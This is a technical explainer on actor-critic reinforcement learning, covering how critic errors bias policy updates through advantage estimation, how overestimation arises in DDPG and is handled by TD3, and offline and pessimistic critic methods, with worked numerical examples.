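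Some writers do not count a baseline as a critic. The lecture slides *From Policy Gradient to Actor-Critic methods* quote the textbook by Sutton and Barto, which reserves the word for estimates used in bootstrapping because, it says, only bootstrapping introduces bias. Bias here means an error that remains in the average update however many samples go into it. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) makes the same distinction, stating that baselines affect only the variance of the gradient estimate, while an imperfect critic biases it. Later work on language models mostly calls the network a critic whether it serves as a baseline or is used in bootstrapping.

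### Generalised advantage estimation

An algorithm can bootstrap after a single step, wait for the complete return, or blend the two. Schulman and colleagues analysed a formula for the blend, which they called generalised advantage estimation. Write the temporal-difference error at time $t$ as

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The generalised advantage estimate is then

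$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

where $\lambda$ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. The formula comes from averaging many estimates of the advantage. One uses a single real reward and then the critic, another uses two real rewards and then the critic, and so on. The estimate with $k$ real rewards gets the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, so a larger $\lambda$ shifts weight towards the estimates that contain more real rewards.

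Collecting the rewards and the critic's estimates separately shows what $\lambda$ controls:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, r_{t+l+1} \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{\infty} \gamma^l \lambda^{l-1}\, \hat V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; \hat V(s_t)$$

The first sum contains the real rewards, the second contains the bootstrapped estimates, and the last term is the baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ the two sums reduce to the next reward and the discounted next estimate, and subtracting the baseline gives the one-step temporal-difference error. At $\lambda = 1$ the factor $(1-\lambda)$ removes the second sum, because the two occurrences of each intermediate estimate in the original formula then cancel. For example, $\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})$ is added in $\delta_t$ and subtracted in $\gamma\delta_{t+1}$. This leaves the full discounted return minus a baseline, so by the proof above the critic's errors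 no longer affect the average update.

The discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces noise by shrinking later rewards, but Schulman and colleagues treat the undiscounted sum of rewards as the real goal. By that standard, a $\gamma$ below 1 biases the update even if the critic is perfect. A $\lambda$ below 1, by contrast, introduces bias only if the critic is wrong.

"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" describes bias as more dangerous than variance, because bias can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data. Still, accepting a little bias by setting $\lambda$ slightly below 1 helped in the paper's experiments. On the cart and pole, averaged over 21 runs, the best results came with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. A simulated two-legged walker did best between 0.96 and 0.99. For a biped learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally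 well. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 led to "excessive bias and poor performance".

### Two paths

Suppose an agent initially chooses between two paths with equal probability, and the discount factor is 1. Path A leads to a state the critic estimates at 0.2, and then to a reward of 1. Path B leads to a state the critic estimates at 0.9, and then to a reward of 0. The first step on either path earns no reward. The critic estimates the starting state at 0.5, which is correct.

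On path A, the temporal-difference errors are $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ for the first step and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for the second. On path B they are $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$. The estimated advantages of the first step are therefore

$$\hat A(\text{A}) = -0.3 + 0.8\lambda \qquad\qquad \hat A(\text{B}) = 0.4 - 0.9\lambda$$

| $\lambda$ | Path A | Path B | Path that gains probability on average |
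|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.2 | −0.14 | 0.22 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.05 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | −0.455 | A |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | A |

The two advantages are equal at $\lambda = 0.7/1.7$, or about 0.41. Below that value, the average update moves the actor towards the path that gives no reward. More attempts with the same critic would not help, because each would contain the same error. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantages are exactly right, although the critic still ranks the two states in the wrong order.

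Changing the estimate for the starting state from 0.5 to 50 lowers both advantages by 49.5 and leaves the crossing point at 0.41. This error in the baseline doesn't affect which path has the larger advantage, but errors of less than 1 in the bootstrapped estimates determine it whenever $\lambda$ is small.

Whether a given $\lambda$ is safe depends on how long the outcome takes to arrive. Suppose the final reward on both paths comes 100 steps after the first state instead of one, and the critic's estimate stays constant along each path. The outcome then enters the advantage with weight $\lambda^{100}$ instead of $\lambda$, and the actor moves towards A only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.991. With $\lambda = 0.95$, which was well above the threshold on the short paths, the outcome has a weight of 0.006 and the actor learns to take B.

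Bias does not always do damage. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the gap between the two advantages is 0.15 in A's favour when it should be 1, so the actor still learns to prefer A, but slowly. If the critic had overrated A's state and underrated B's, the actor would have learned to prefer A too fast. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves more generally that bias in the gradient can speed up or slow down convergence, depending on whether it points with or against the true gradient, and that the actor can still improve at every step on average if the bias is small compared with the true gradient.

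### The critic as a shaping reward

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise wait too long for a signal. This is called reward shaping, and it can teach the learner the wrong behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress along the way. The agent learned to ride in a loop instead, collecting the reward for progress on each lap.

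Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ (phi) that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The best policy for the new rewards is then also the best policy for the old ones. An agent that rides towards the goal gains potential, but it has to give the potential back when it rides away, so a lap earns nothing extra. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack this form.

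With the critic as the potential, the reward after shaping is $r + \gamma\hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, which is the temporal-difference error. Schulman and colleagues therefore also interpreted the generalised advantage estimate as a sum of shaped rewards with the steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues requires the same discount in the shaping term and in the sum, so the potentials cancel at $\lambda = 1$ but not at smaller values. On path B, the agent gains 0.4 for entering the overrated state and loses 0.9 when it leaves, but the loss counts only $\lambda$ times as much as the gain. At $\lambda = 0$ the first step's advantage doesn't include the loss at all, much as the cyclist received no penalty for riding away from the goal.

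The steeper discount is meant to reduce noise. If the critic equals the true value function, shaping moves the whole average effect of an action into the very next reward. The later terms are then only noise for judging that action, and cutting them off loses nothing. But when the critic is wrong, the later terms also contain the correction for its errors.

### When the critic corrects itself

So far we have assumed a fixed critic. In most actor-critic training, the critic learns alongside the actor, and this learning can correct the critic's errors. In a related setting, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that certain learners make the same updates whether they receive potential-based shaping rewards or start with the potential added to their initial action values. For these learners, a wrong potential is no worse than a wrong initial guess,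 which experience can correct.

In the two-path example, take the worst setting, $\lambda = 0$, and suppose that each visit to B's state moves the critic's estimate halfway towards the 0 that follows. The estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.45, then 0.225, then 0.1125. A's estimate is still 0.2, so after the third visit the actor's updates start to favour A. The actor's mistake helped to correct itself, because the more often the actor took B, the faster the critic learned that B yields no reward. Visits to A would speed this up further by raising A's estimate.

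For this to work, the critic has to keep up with changes in the actor, which is why Konda and Tsitsiklis made the critic learn faster. *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the algorithm as gradient ascent in slightly wrong directions. For linear critics, the error in these directions shrinks as the critic gets more updates for each update of the actor.

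Correction fails if the critic cannot distinguish the relevant states. Suppose B's state looks the same to the critic as another state, C, which is worth 1 and which the agent reaches from elsewhere nine times as often. The best single estimate for the pair is 0.9. A's state looks the same as a state D, which is worth 0 and comes up four times as often, so the best estimate for that pair is 0.2. These are the estimates from the example, and further training widens the gap between them. Once the actor always takes B, visits to B double, but the estimate for B and C drops only to 9/11, or 0.82. Visits to A stop, and the estimate for A and D falls to 0. The actor keeps choosing B, which returns nothing, because the critic gives it nearly the same value as C.

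Freezing the critic also prevents correction. If an engineer stops updating the critic while the actor continues to learn, the estimate for B stays at 0.9 however often B returns less than that, and with $\lambda = 0$ the actor settles on B permanently.

A third failure occurs when the agent stops visiting the states whose values the critic has wrong. Underestimates are especially prone to this because they steer the actor away from the visits that would correct them, whereas overestimates attract those visits. Suppose B is worth 0.5 and the critic estimates this correctly, but it still estimates A's state at 0.2 instead of 1. The actor then becomes less likely to choose A. Unless the critic learns quickly, the actor may stop taking A before the estimate has risen far enough, and after that the critic gets no new evidence about A's state.

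### How good the value networks were

The errors in these examples are made up. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) measured the size of real ones in two widely used algorithms, TRPO and PPO, both of which limit how far a single update can change the policy. The agents controlled simulated robots, including a two-legged walker, and used generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$.

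The critics were trained to predict the previous critic's estimate plus the estimated advantage. On held-out data, their error against this target was small, but they were off by about 50 per cent against the actual returns. A target that contains the critic's own earlier estimates is easier to match than the actual returns, much as a small Bellman error is easier to reach than a small value error.

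Ilyas and colleagues also compared three baselines: the critic, a far more accurate value function fitted to five million samples from the current policy, and zero. The accurate function reduced noise much more than the critic did. With the usual batch of about 2,000 samples, the critic's improvement over zero looked small. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. So a critic that estimates value poorly can still be very useful to the actor.

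Their other well-known result was that while agents were improving, their gradient estimates correlated poorly with the "true" gradient, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. This is evidence about noise more than about the critic's bias. For the humanoid robot, they computed the "true" gradient by averaging the same formula over ten million samples. That formula already contains estimated advantages, so a consistent error in them would appear in the "true" gradient too.

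Later work found the same weakness and some ways to reduce it. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, report that value networks get stuck in local optima and fit actual returns poorly. Searching among randomly altered copies of the network improved the value estimates, and the actors reached higher returns. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes the circular target in training a language model on mathematics. When the critic's target bootstrapped at $\lambda = 0.99$, the critic soon accounted for nearly all the variation in its target, but the actor's training stayed unstable. Training the critic on the final reward alone, while keeping the actor's $\lambda$ at 0.99, made the actor's reward more stable.

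### Noise and direction

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them on language models. The method with a critic was PPO. The method without one was GRPO, which lets the actor make several attempts from the same starting point and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Both used the same rule for updating the actor and differed in how they estimated advantages. (GRPO's average includes the attempt under evaluation, so its baseline does depend slightly on the action. The effect is to shorten the average gradient, by one sixteenth for a group of 16, without turning it.)

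Wei and colleagues describe each method with two numbers. Alignment, $c$, measures direction: it is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The noise scale, $\nu$ (nu), is the variance of the gradient from a single attempt, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is approximately

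$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$, and the expression approaches $c$ but never exceeds it. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't cancel the critic's error, which is the same each time the agent reaches a given state.

This can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose a method with a critic has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and a method without one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 16 attempts per batch, the expected cosines are about 0.30 and 0.13, so the critic helps a lot. With 4,096 attempts, they are 0.79 and 0.90, so the method without a critic is better. The two cosines are equal at a batch size of 1,500.

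The experiments varied the batch size, the length of the task and the degree of bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ to the length of the attempt, so that at the first step of a long attempt the actual outcome had a weight of about 0.00005 with heavy bootstrapping, 0.14 with moderate and 0.51 with light. The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the actor swings a pole upright, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The language models solved mathematics problems or carried out tasks in a computer terminal. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO either beat PPO or finished level with it.

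| Task | Heavy bootstrapping | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO from 65,536 | level from 65,536 | level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO from 4,096 | level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
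| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | level from 1,024 | level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | not tested | level from 2,048 | level from 2,048 |

Heavy bootstrapping, which gives the actor most of its signal from the critic, helped the actor when data were scarce but held it back when they were plentiful. PPO usually beat GRPO with small batches, and the version with heavy bootstrapping was the first to lose its lead as batches grew. In mathematics with 4 attempts per batch, PPO with heavy bootstrapping averaged 42.4 per cent on the test problems and GRPO averaged 40.3. With 4,096 attempts, the heavy version reached 46.9 and GRPO 48.1, while the moderate and light versions were level with GRPO.

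Training with a critic still gave higher scores on the longer HalfCheetah tasks at the largest batches tested. Wei and colleagues also ran PPO on the control tasks with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of the light version's at every batch size. So most of the critic's benefit there probably came from its use as a baseline, where its errors cannot bias the actor, rather than from bootstrapping.

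They checked the explanation directly on the control tasks by stopping training at intervals and computing a nearly exact gradient from about two million attempts. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average gradient was less well aligned with this gradient than GRPO's was at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, and with heavy bootstrapping the alignment worsened as training went on. But PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The formula predicted the measured cosines in HalfCheetah with a median error of 0.003.

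It is less able to explain which method scores higher. GRPO's noise scale on the 200-step HalfCheetah task averaged about 4,000 before scores levelled off, so at a batch size of 65,536 noise should have lowered its cosine by only about 3 per cent. PPO with moderate or light bootstrapping still scored higher. Wei and colleagues caution that their analysis covers a single update from a fixed policy, and that the two methods may follow different paths over thousands of updates. They also measured alignment only in the control tasks, and the terminal results come from one training run per setting.

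Engineers accept some bias because it can reduce the computing needed. On the terminal tasks, PPO with moderate bootstrapping and 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours on a single graphics processor instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per batch, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computing.

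## How actors exploit overestimated actions

REINFORCE and PPO train the actor on real rewards, even when a critic also contributes to the update. Some other algorithms shift the actor's output in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, so rewards influence the actor only through what the critic has learned from them. The critic's estimate becomes the actor's training objective, and the actor tends to find actions that the critic overrates.

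### Following the critic's slope

David Silver and colleagues published the method behind these algorithms, the deterministic policy gradient, in 2014. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state instead of a set of probabilities. The action $\pi_\theta(s)$ is usually a continuous quantity, such as the force of a push. The direction that raises average return fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\,\nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\right]$$

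The factor $\nabla_a Q^\pi$ measures how much the return would rise if the push were slightly harder. The factor $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ measures how each of the actor's parameters affects the force of the push. Their product gives the change in the parameters that adjusts the push to increase the return.

The formula requires the true value function, so a practical algorithm has to use the critic instead. In 2015 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues did this with neural networks in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains the actor and critic on samples from it. The actor's objective is the average of $\hat Q(s, \pi_\theta(s))$ over stored states. Engineers like this design because the actor learns roughly where the highest estimate lies, and no algorithm can compare infinitely many forces one by one.

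Suppose a push of force $a$ has a true value of $3-(a-1)^2$, so the best force is 1, but the critic estimates its value as $3-(a-2)^2$. The actor starts at force 1, where the slope of the critic's estimate is 2. A step size of 0.1 therefore moves the actor to 1.2, and further steps take it towards 2. A push of force 2 has a true value of 2, but the critic estimates 3. The critic's errors average zero over forces from 1 to 2, ranging from 1 too low at force 1 to 1 too high at force 2, but the actor still moves to the force in that range that the critic overestimates most.

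### How selection turns noise into bias

The same thing happens with purely random errors. Suppose an agent can choose among 10 actions, all truly worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 10 is 1.54 on average, so the action that looks best is overestimated by that much. The average overestimate grows with the number of actions, reaching 2.51 with 100 actions and 3.24 with 1,000.

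In general, for errors $\epsilon_a$ that average zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \bigl(Q(s,a) + \epsilon_a\bigr)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a Q(s,a)$$

because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, and that one is right on average. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the effect in reinforcement learning in 1993. James Smith and Robert Winkler found it in business decisions and in 2006 named it the optimizer's curse: people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate was unbiased.

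Choosing among ten worthless actions loses no reward, but the inflated estimate does harm when the critic bootstraps from it. Suppose every state offers ten worthless actions and the critic makes fresh errors of the same size in each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic values the last decision before the end at 1.54, the one before it at $0.9 \times 1.54 + 1.54 = 2.92$, and the one before that at 4.17. Far from the end, the estimate approaches 15.4, or 154 with a discount factor of 0.99, although no action ever earns a reward. An actor choosing between this region and a state that is really worth 10 could well choose the worthless region.

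An actor that climbs a slope takes small steps instead of picking the best item from a list, so it is less obvious that it causes the same bias. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that it does under fairly mild conditions. Imagine two copies of an actor that each take one small step. One copy, $\pi_c$, follows the critic's slope, and the other, $\pi_t$, follows the slope of the true value function. The critic then rates $\pi_c$ at least as highly as $\pi_t$, while $\pi_t$ is truly worth at least as much as $\pi_c$. If the critic does not underestimate $\pi_t$ on average, it follows that

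$$\hat Q(\pi_c) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\pi_t) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_t) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_c)$$

so the critic overestimates the actor that has just learned from it. The overestimate from one step may be tiny. But the critic's next targets contain it, the actor climbs the new estimates, and the two can push each other further from the truth.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In actor-critic learning, the measure is the critic's estimate and the goal is the true value.

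David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and two of them matter most for critics. In regressional Goodhart, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, optimization leaves the range in which the correlation held. (The other two, in the summary given by *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), are causal Goodhart, in which raising the measure fails to raise the goal because the link between them was not causal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which someone games the measure.)

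Regressional Goodhart is usually mild. Suppose now that the ten actions differ, with true values normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the critic's errors have the same spread. On average, the critic then estimates the best-looking action at 2.18, twice its true value of 1.09. Choosing this action is still much better than choosing at random, and an engineer who knew both spreads could remove the bias by halving every estimate. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat.

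Extremal Goodhart can be far worse. Suppose the critic was trained only on pushes with forces from 0 to 2, and harder pushes were better within that range. It may well extend the trend and assign a high value to a push of 10, even though one that hard would tear the pole off its hinge. The actor follows the critic's rising estimates out of the range where they were accurate. More data from the old range would not help. Halving all the estimates would not help either, because a push of 10 would still have the highest estimate.

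Even without extrapolation, the harm depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. With normally distributed discrepancies, the harm is weak. If enormous discrepancies are common enough, and more common than enormous values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so higher-scoring options there tend to be worse. The model doesn't establish which case describes a neural critic, and the critic's average error on ordinary actions can't settle the question either.

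### Taking the lower of two critics

To test whether overestimation occurs in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. During training, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the current policy's actual discounted return, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated on both tasks.

Another of their experiments isolated the actor's role in this. DDPG computes the critic's targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, called a target network, to keep the targets steady. On the hopper, the researchers varied how fast this copy changed. The estimates converged to similar values at every speed when the policy was fixed, but diverged wildly with fast-changing copies when the actor learned from the critic.

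Earlier algorithms without a separate actor reduced overestimation by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another. Fujimoto and colleagues found that using the target network as the evaluator barely helped with actor-critic methods, because actors change slowly and the two networks stayed too similar. Training two separate actor-critic pairs worked better but still left some overestimation.

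Their own algorithm, TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), has one actor and two critics. Both critics learn from the same target,

$$y = r + \gamma \min\left(\hat Q_1(s',a'),\, \hat Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

where $a'$ is the actor's action in the next state plus a little random noise. The ten worthless actions show what the minimum does. The actor picks the action that critic 1 rates highest, and that rating averages 1.54. If critic 2 has independent errors, it rates the same action at 0 on average, and the lower of the two ratings averages −0.05. The bias has almost disappeared. But if the two critics made identical errors, the lower rating would still average 1.54. Real critics fall somewhere in between, since they learn from the same replay buffer and the same targets.

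Another weakness is that deterministic actors tend to overfit to peaks in the critic's estimates (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The noise in $a'$ flattens narrow peaks by averaging over nearby actions. TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so that the critics can reduce their errors before the actor exploits them again.

Fujimoto and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to measure what each contributes. The table shows average returns at the end of training over ten runs. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

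| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the lower-of-two rule | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without the delayed actor | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without the noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without all three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

Of the three changes, the lower-of-two rule mattered most on three of the four tasks. On Ant, removing it reduced the return by four fifths. On HalfCheetah, removing it made almost no difference, and adding only this rule to the version with none of the changes lowered the return from 8,401 to 6,470.

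The loss on HalfCheetah is a reminder that the rule has its own bias. When the actor has not selected an action for its high rating, the lower of two independent ratings is 0.56 too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids underestimated actions and so the errors don't spread through its updates. But the actor also never learns the value of the actions it avoids.

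### When the actor cannot try the action

An agent that can act in its environment tends to correct overestimates by trying the overrated actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps, so it cannot try them. Engineers use offline learning where experiments would be expensive or dangerous.

The problem arises in the critic's target, $r + \gamma \hat Q(s', \pi_\theta(s'))$. The reward and the next state come from the data, but the actor chooses the next action, which may be unlike any in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error in the value estimate extrapolation error.

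Suppose the data contain a push of force 1 that earns no reward and leaves the cart in the same state. Its true value is 0. The critic initially estimates it at 1, and its network generalises so that a push of force 2, which is not in the data, gets an estimate 10 per cent higher than force 1. The actor therefore chooses force 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round sets the target for force 1 to $0.99 \times 1.1 = 1.089$ times its previous estimate. After 100 rounds the estimate is about 5,000, and it keeps growing. A single real attempt at force 2 would show that it earns nothing, but no new attempts are added to the data.

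Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG on three fixed data sets from the hopper. The first held a million steps from an agent trained with a lot of random exploration. The second came from a trained expert. For the third, they trained two agents side by side on the same stream of data, with only one of them choosing the actions. In all three cases, the agent that learned only from another agent's data did much worse than the agent that generated it.

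The side-by-side result is the most striking because both agents used the same algorithm and data. The watching agent still fell far behind in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Training on the expert's data did not help either. The watching agent quickly learned to take actions that the expert never took, because the critic extrapolated higher values for them.

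The remedy in the same paper, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the actions the agent can choose. One network learns to generate actions similar to those in the data for a given state. A second network makes small adjustments to these actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the policy that generated the data on every task. It did much better than a demonstrator that took a random action 30 per cent of the time.

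BCQ's drawback is that the agent can't choose a good action that is missing from the data. BCQ only imitates the data if it considers a single proposed action without adjusting it, but with unlimited proposals and adjustments it searches all actions again and loses its protection. Engineers therefore have to choose settings in between. A follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), reports that a version of BCQ beat earlier methods for fixed data, which did worse than the policy that had collected the data. The strongest performers also had stable value estimates.

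### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the actor free to choose any action and change the critic instead. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[\hat Q(s,a)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\bigl[\hat Q(s,a)\bigr]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(\hat Q(s,a) - y\bigr)^2\right]$$

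averaged over the states in the data. Here $\pi$ is the actor, $\pi_D$ is the policy that the data reflect, $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is ordinary critic training. The bracket before it pushes down the estimates for actions that the actor favours and pushes up those for actions that are common in the data. If the critic stores each estimate separately, the minimum lies at

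$$\hat Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the data contain nine pushes to the left for every push to the right, while the actor pushes right nine times in ten. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for a right push falls by 0.8 and the estimate for a left push rises by 0.09. The state's value, averaged over the actor's choices, falls by 0.71. An actor that copied the data would face no penalty. The actor therefore benefits from departing from the data only when the advantage outweighs the penalty.

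Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the critic underestimates the actor's average value in each state of the data with high probability. The critic may still overestimate individual actions, as it does the left push here. A simpler penalty, which only pushes estimates down, extends the guarantee to every action but makes the estimates lower than necessary. In their experiments, conservative Q-learning often reached returns two to five times those of earlier offline methods.

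Bootstrapping accumulates the penalty just as it accumulates errors. If the 0.71 recurs at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the value ends up 71 too low. The penalty also depends on how common an action is, whether or not it is good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data for the walker and HalfCheetah, and conservative Q-learning performed worse as the random share rose. Judging by the formula, this is probably because random steps make the expert's actions a smaller share of the data, which increases the penalty for choosing them.

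### How much pessimism?

By 2021, researchers were treating underestimation in TD3's critics as a separate problem from overestimation, as in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021). Later work shows that the right amount of pessimism depends on the actor, the number of critics and the task.

In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) reduced the size of the actor without changing the critics. Small actors are attractive for robots because only the actor runs after training. They used soft actor-critic, which takes the lower of two critics' estimates and rewards the actor for varying its actions. With actors as small as 1 per cent of the usual size, returns and the critics' estimates fell, and the actors' choices became less varied.

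The main cause seemed to be poor data. When a full-size actor learned from data that a small one had collected, it did worse too. Replacing the lower of the two estimates with their average, or even with the higher one, recovered much of the lost performance. On one hopping task, small actors with these rules sometimes beat the full-size actor with the usual rule. But low estimates can't be the whole explanation, because several other techniques also raised them and barely improved returns.

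Adding critics makes a fixed rule more extreme. The lowest of ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 averages −1.54, the mirror image of the original overestimate. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, replace the minimum with a rule that adjusts itself during training. For each action it computes

$$\text{average estimate} + \kappa \times \text{disagreement}$$

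where disagreement is the average difference between pairs of critics. A negative $\kappa$ (kappa) is pessimistic and a positive one optimistic. The algorithm learns one $\kappa$ for the critics' targets and another for the estimate that the actor climbs.

The critics' $\kappa$ usually became negative, while the actor's stayed near zero or became positive. This combination makes sense for an agent that can still explore, because cautious targets keep inflated estimates from spreading to earlier states, and an actor that favors uncertain actions collects the data that correct those estimates.

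Werge and colleagues tested the adaptive method on 14 control tasks, using ten critics and 20 rounds of training per step in the environment. It had the highest average return on ten tasks, though several of its leads over the closest rival, REDQ, were small. REDQ also has ten critics, but it computes its targets from the lower estimate of two critics chosen at random. Soft actor-critic with ten critics, which by default always takes the minimum, had returns near zero on several tasks. It scored 0 on a task in which a hopper has to stand up, while the adaptive method scored 935. With only two critics and one round of training per step, the adaptive method performed about as well as existing methods.

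Disagreement between critics mostly reflects a lack of data. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) argues that algorithms should explore where data is lacking, not penalise it. The proposed algorithm, STAC, uses a single critic to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its one-step target, which varies because of chance in the environment and changes in the actor. Both the critic's targets and the actor use $\mu - \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism.

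| $\beta$ | Hopper | Humanoid | HalfCheetah | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,132 | 5,624 | 14,490 | 266 |
| 0.125 | 1,309 | 8,407 | 12,300 | 264 |
| 0.25 | 2,643 | 8,278 | 13,385 | 157 |
| 0.375 | 3,318 | 7,587 | 11,042 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3,364 | 6,931 | 7,603 | −78 |

STAC performed best with the most pessimism on the hopper task and with none on the lunar lander task. Özalp could find the right setting only by trial and error, and calls this the method's main bottleneck. With the best setting for each task, STAC beat all three other algorithms on four of the nine tasks. Each setting was run only five times, so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

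This kind of pessimism also changes what the actor optimizes. Suppose one action always returns 5, and another returns 6 on average with a standard deviation of 4. With $\beta = 0.5$, the actor compares 5 with $6 - 2 = 4$ and takes the action with the lower average return, even though the critic has made no error. Özalp demonstrated this with a simulated point that had to reach a target past a danger zone. Crossing the zone carried a small chance of a large penalty, but the rewards were set so that the straight path still gave the best average return. As $\beta$ increased, the trained agents increasingly went around the zone.

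## How trained agents come to pursue substitute goals

When a critic overestimates returns, comparing its estimates with actual returns can reveal the error. But an agent can have a well-chosen reward function, an accurate critic and high returns throughout training, and still pursue the wrong goal when its surroundings change. This can happen whenever two goals earn the same reward in training.

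### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

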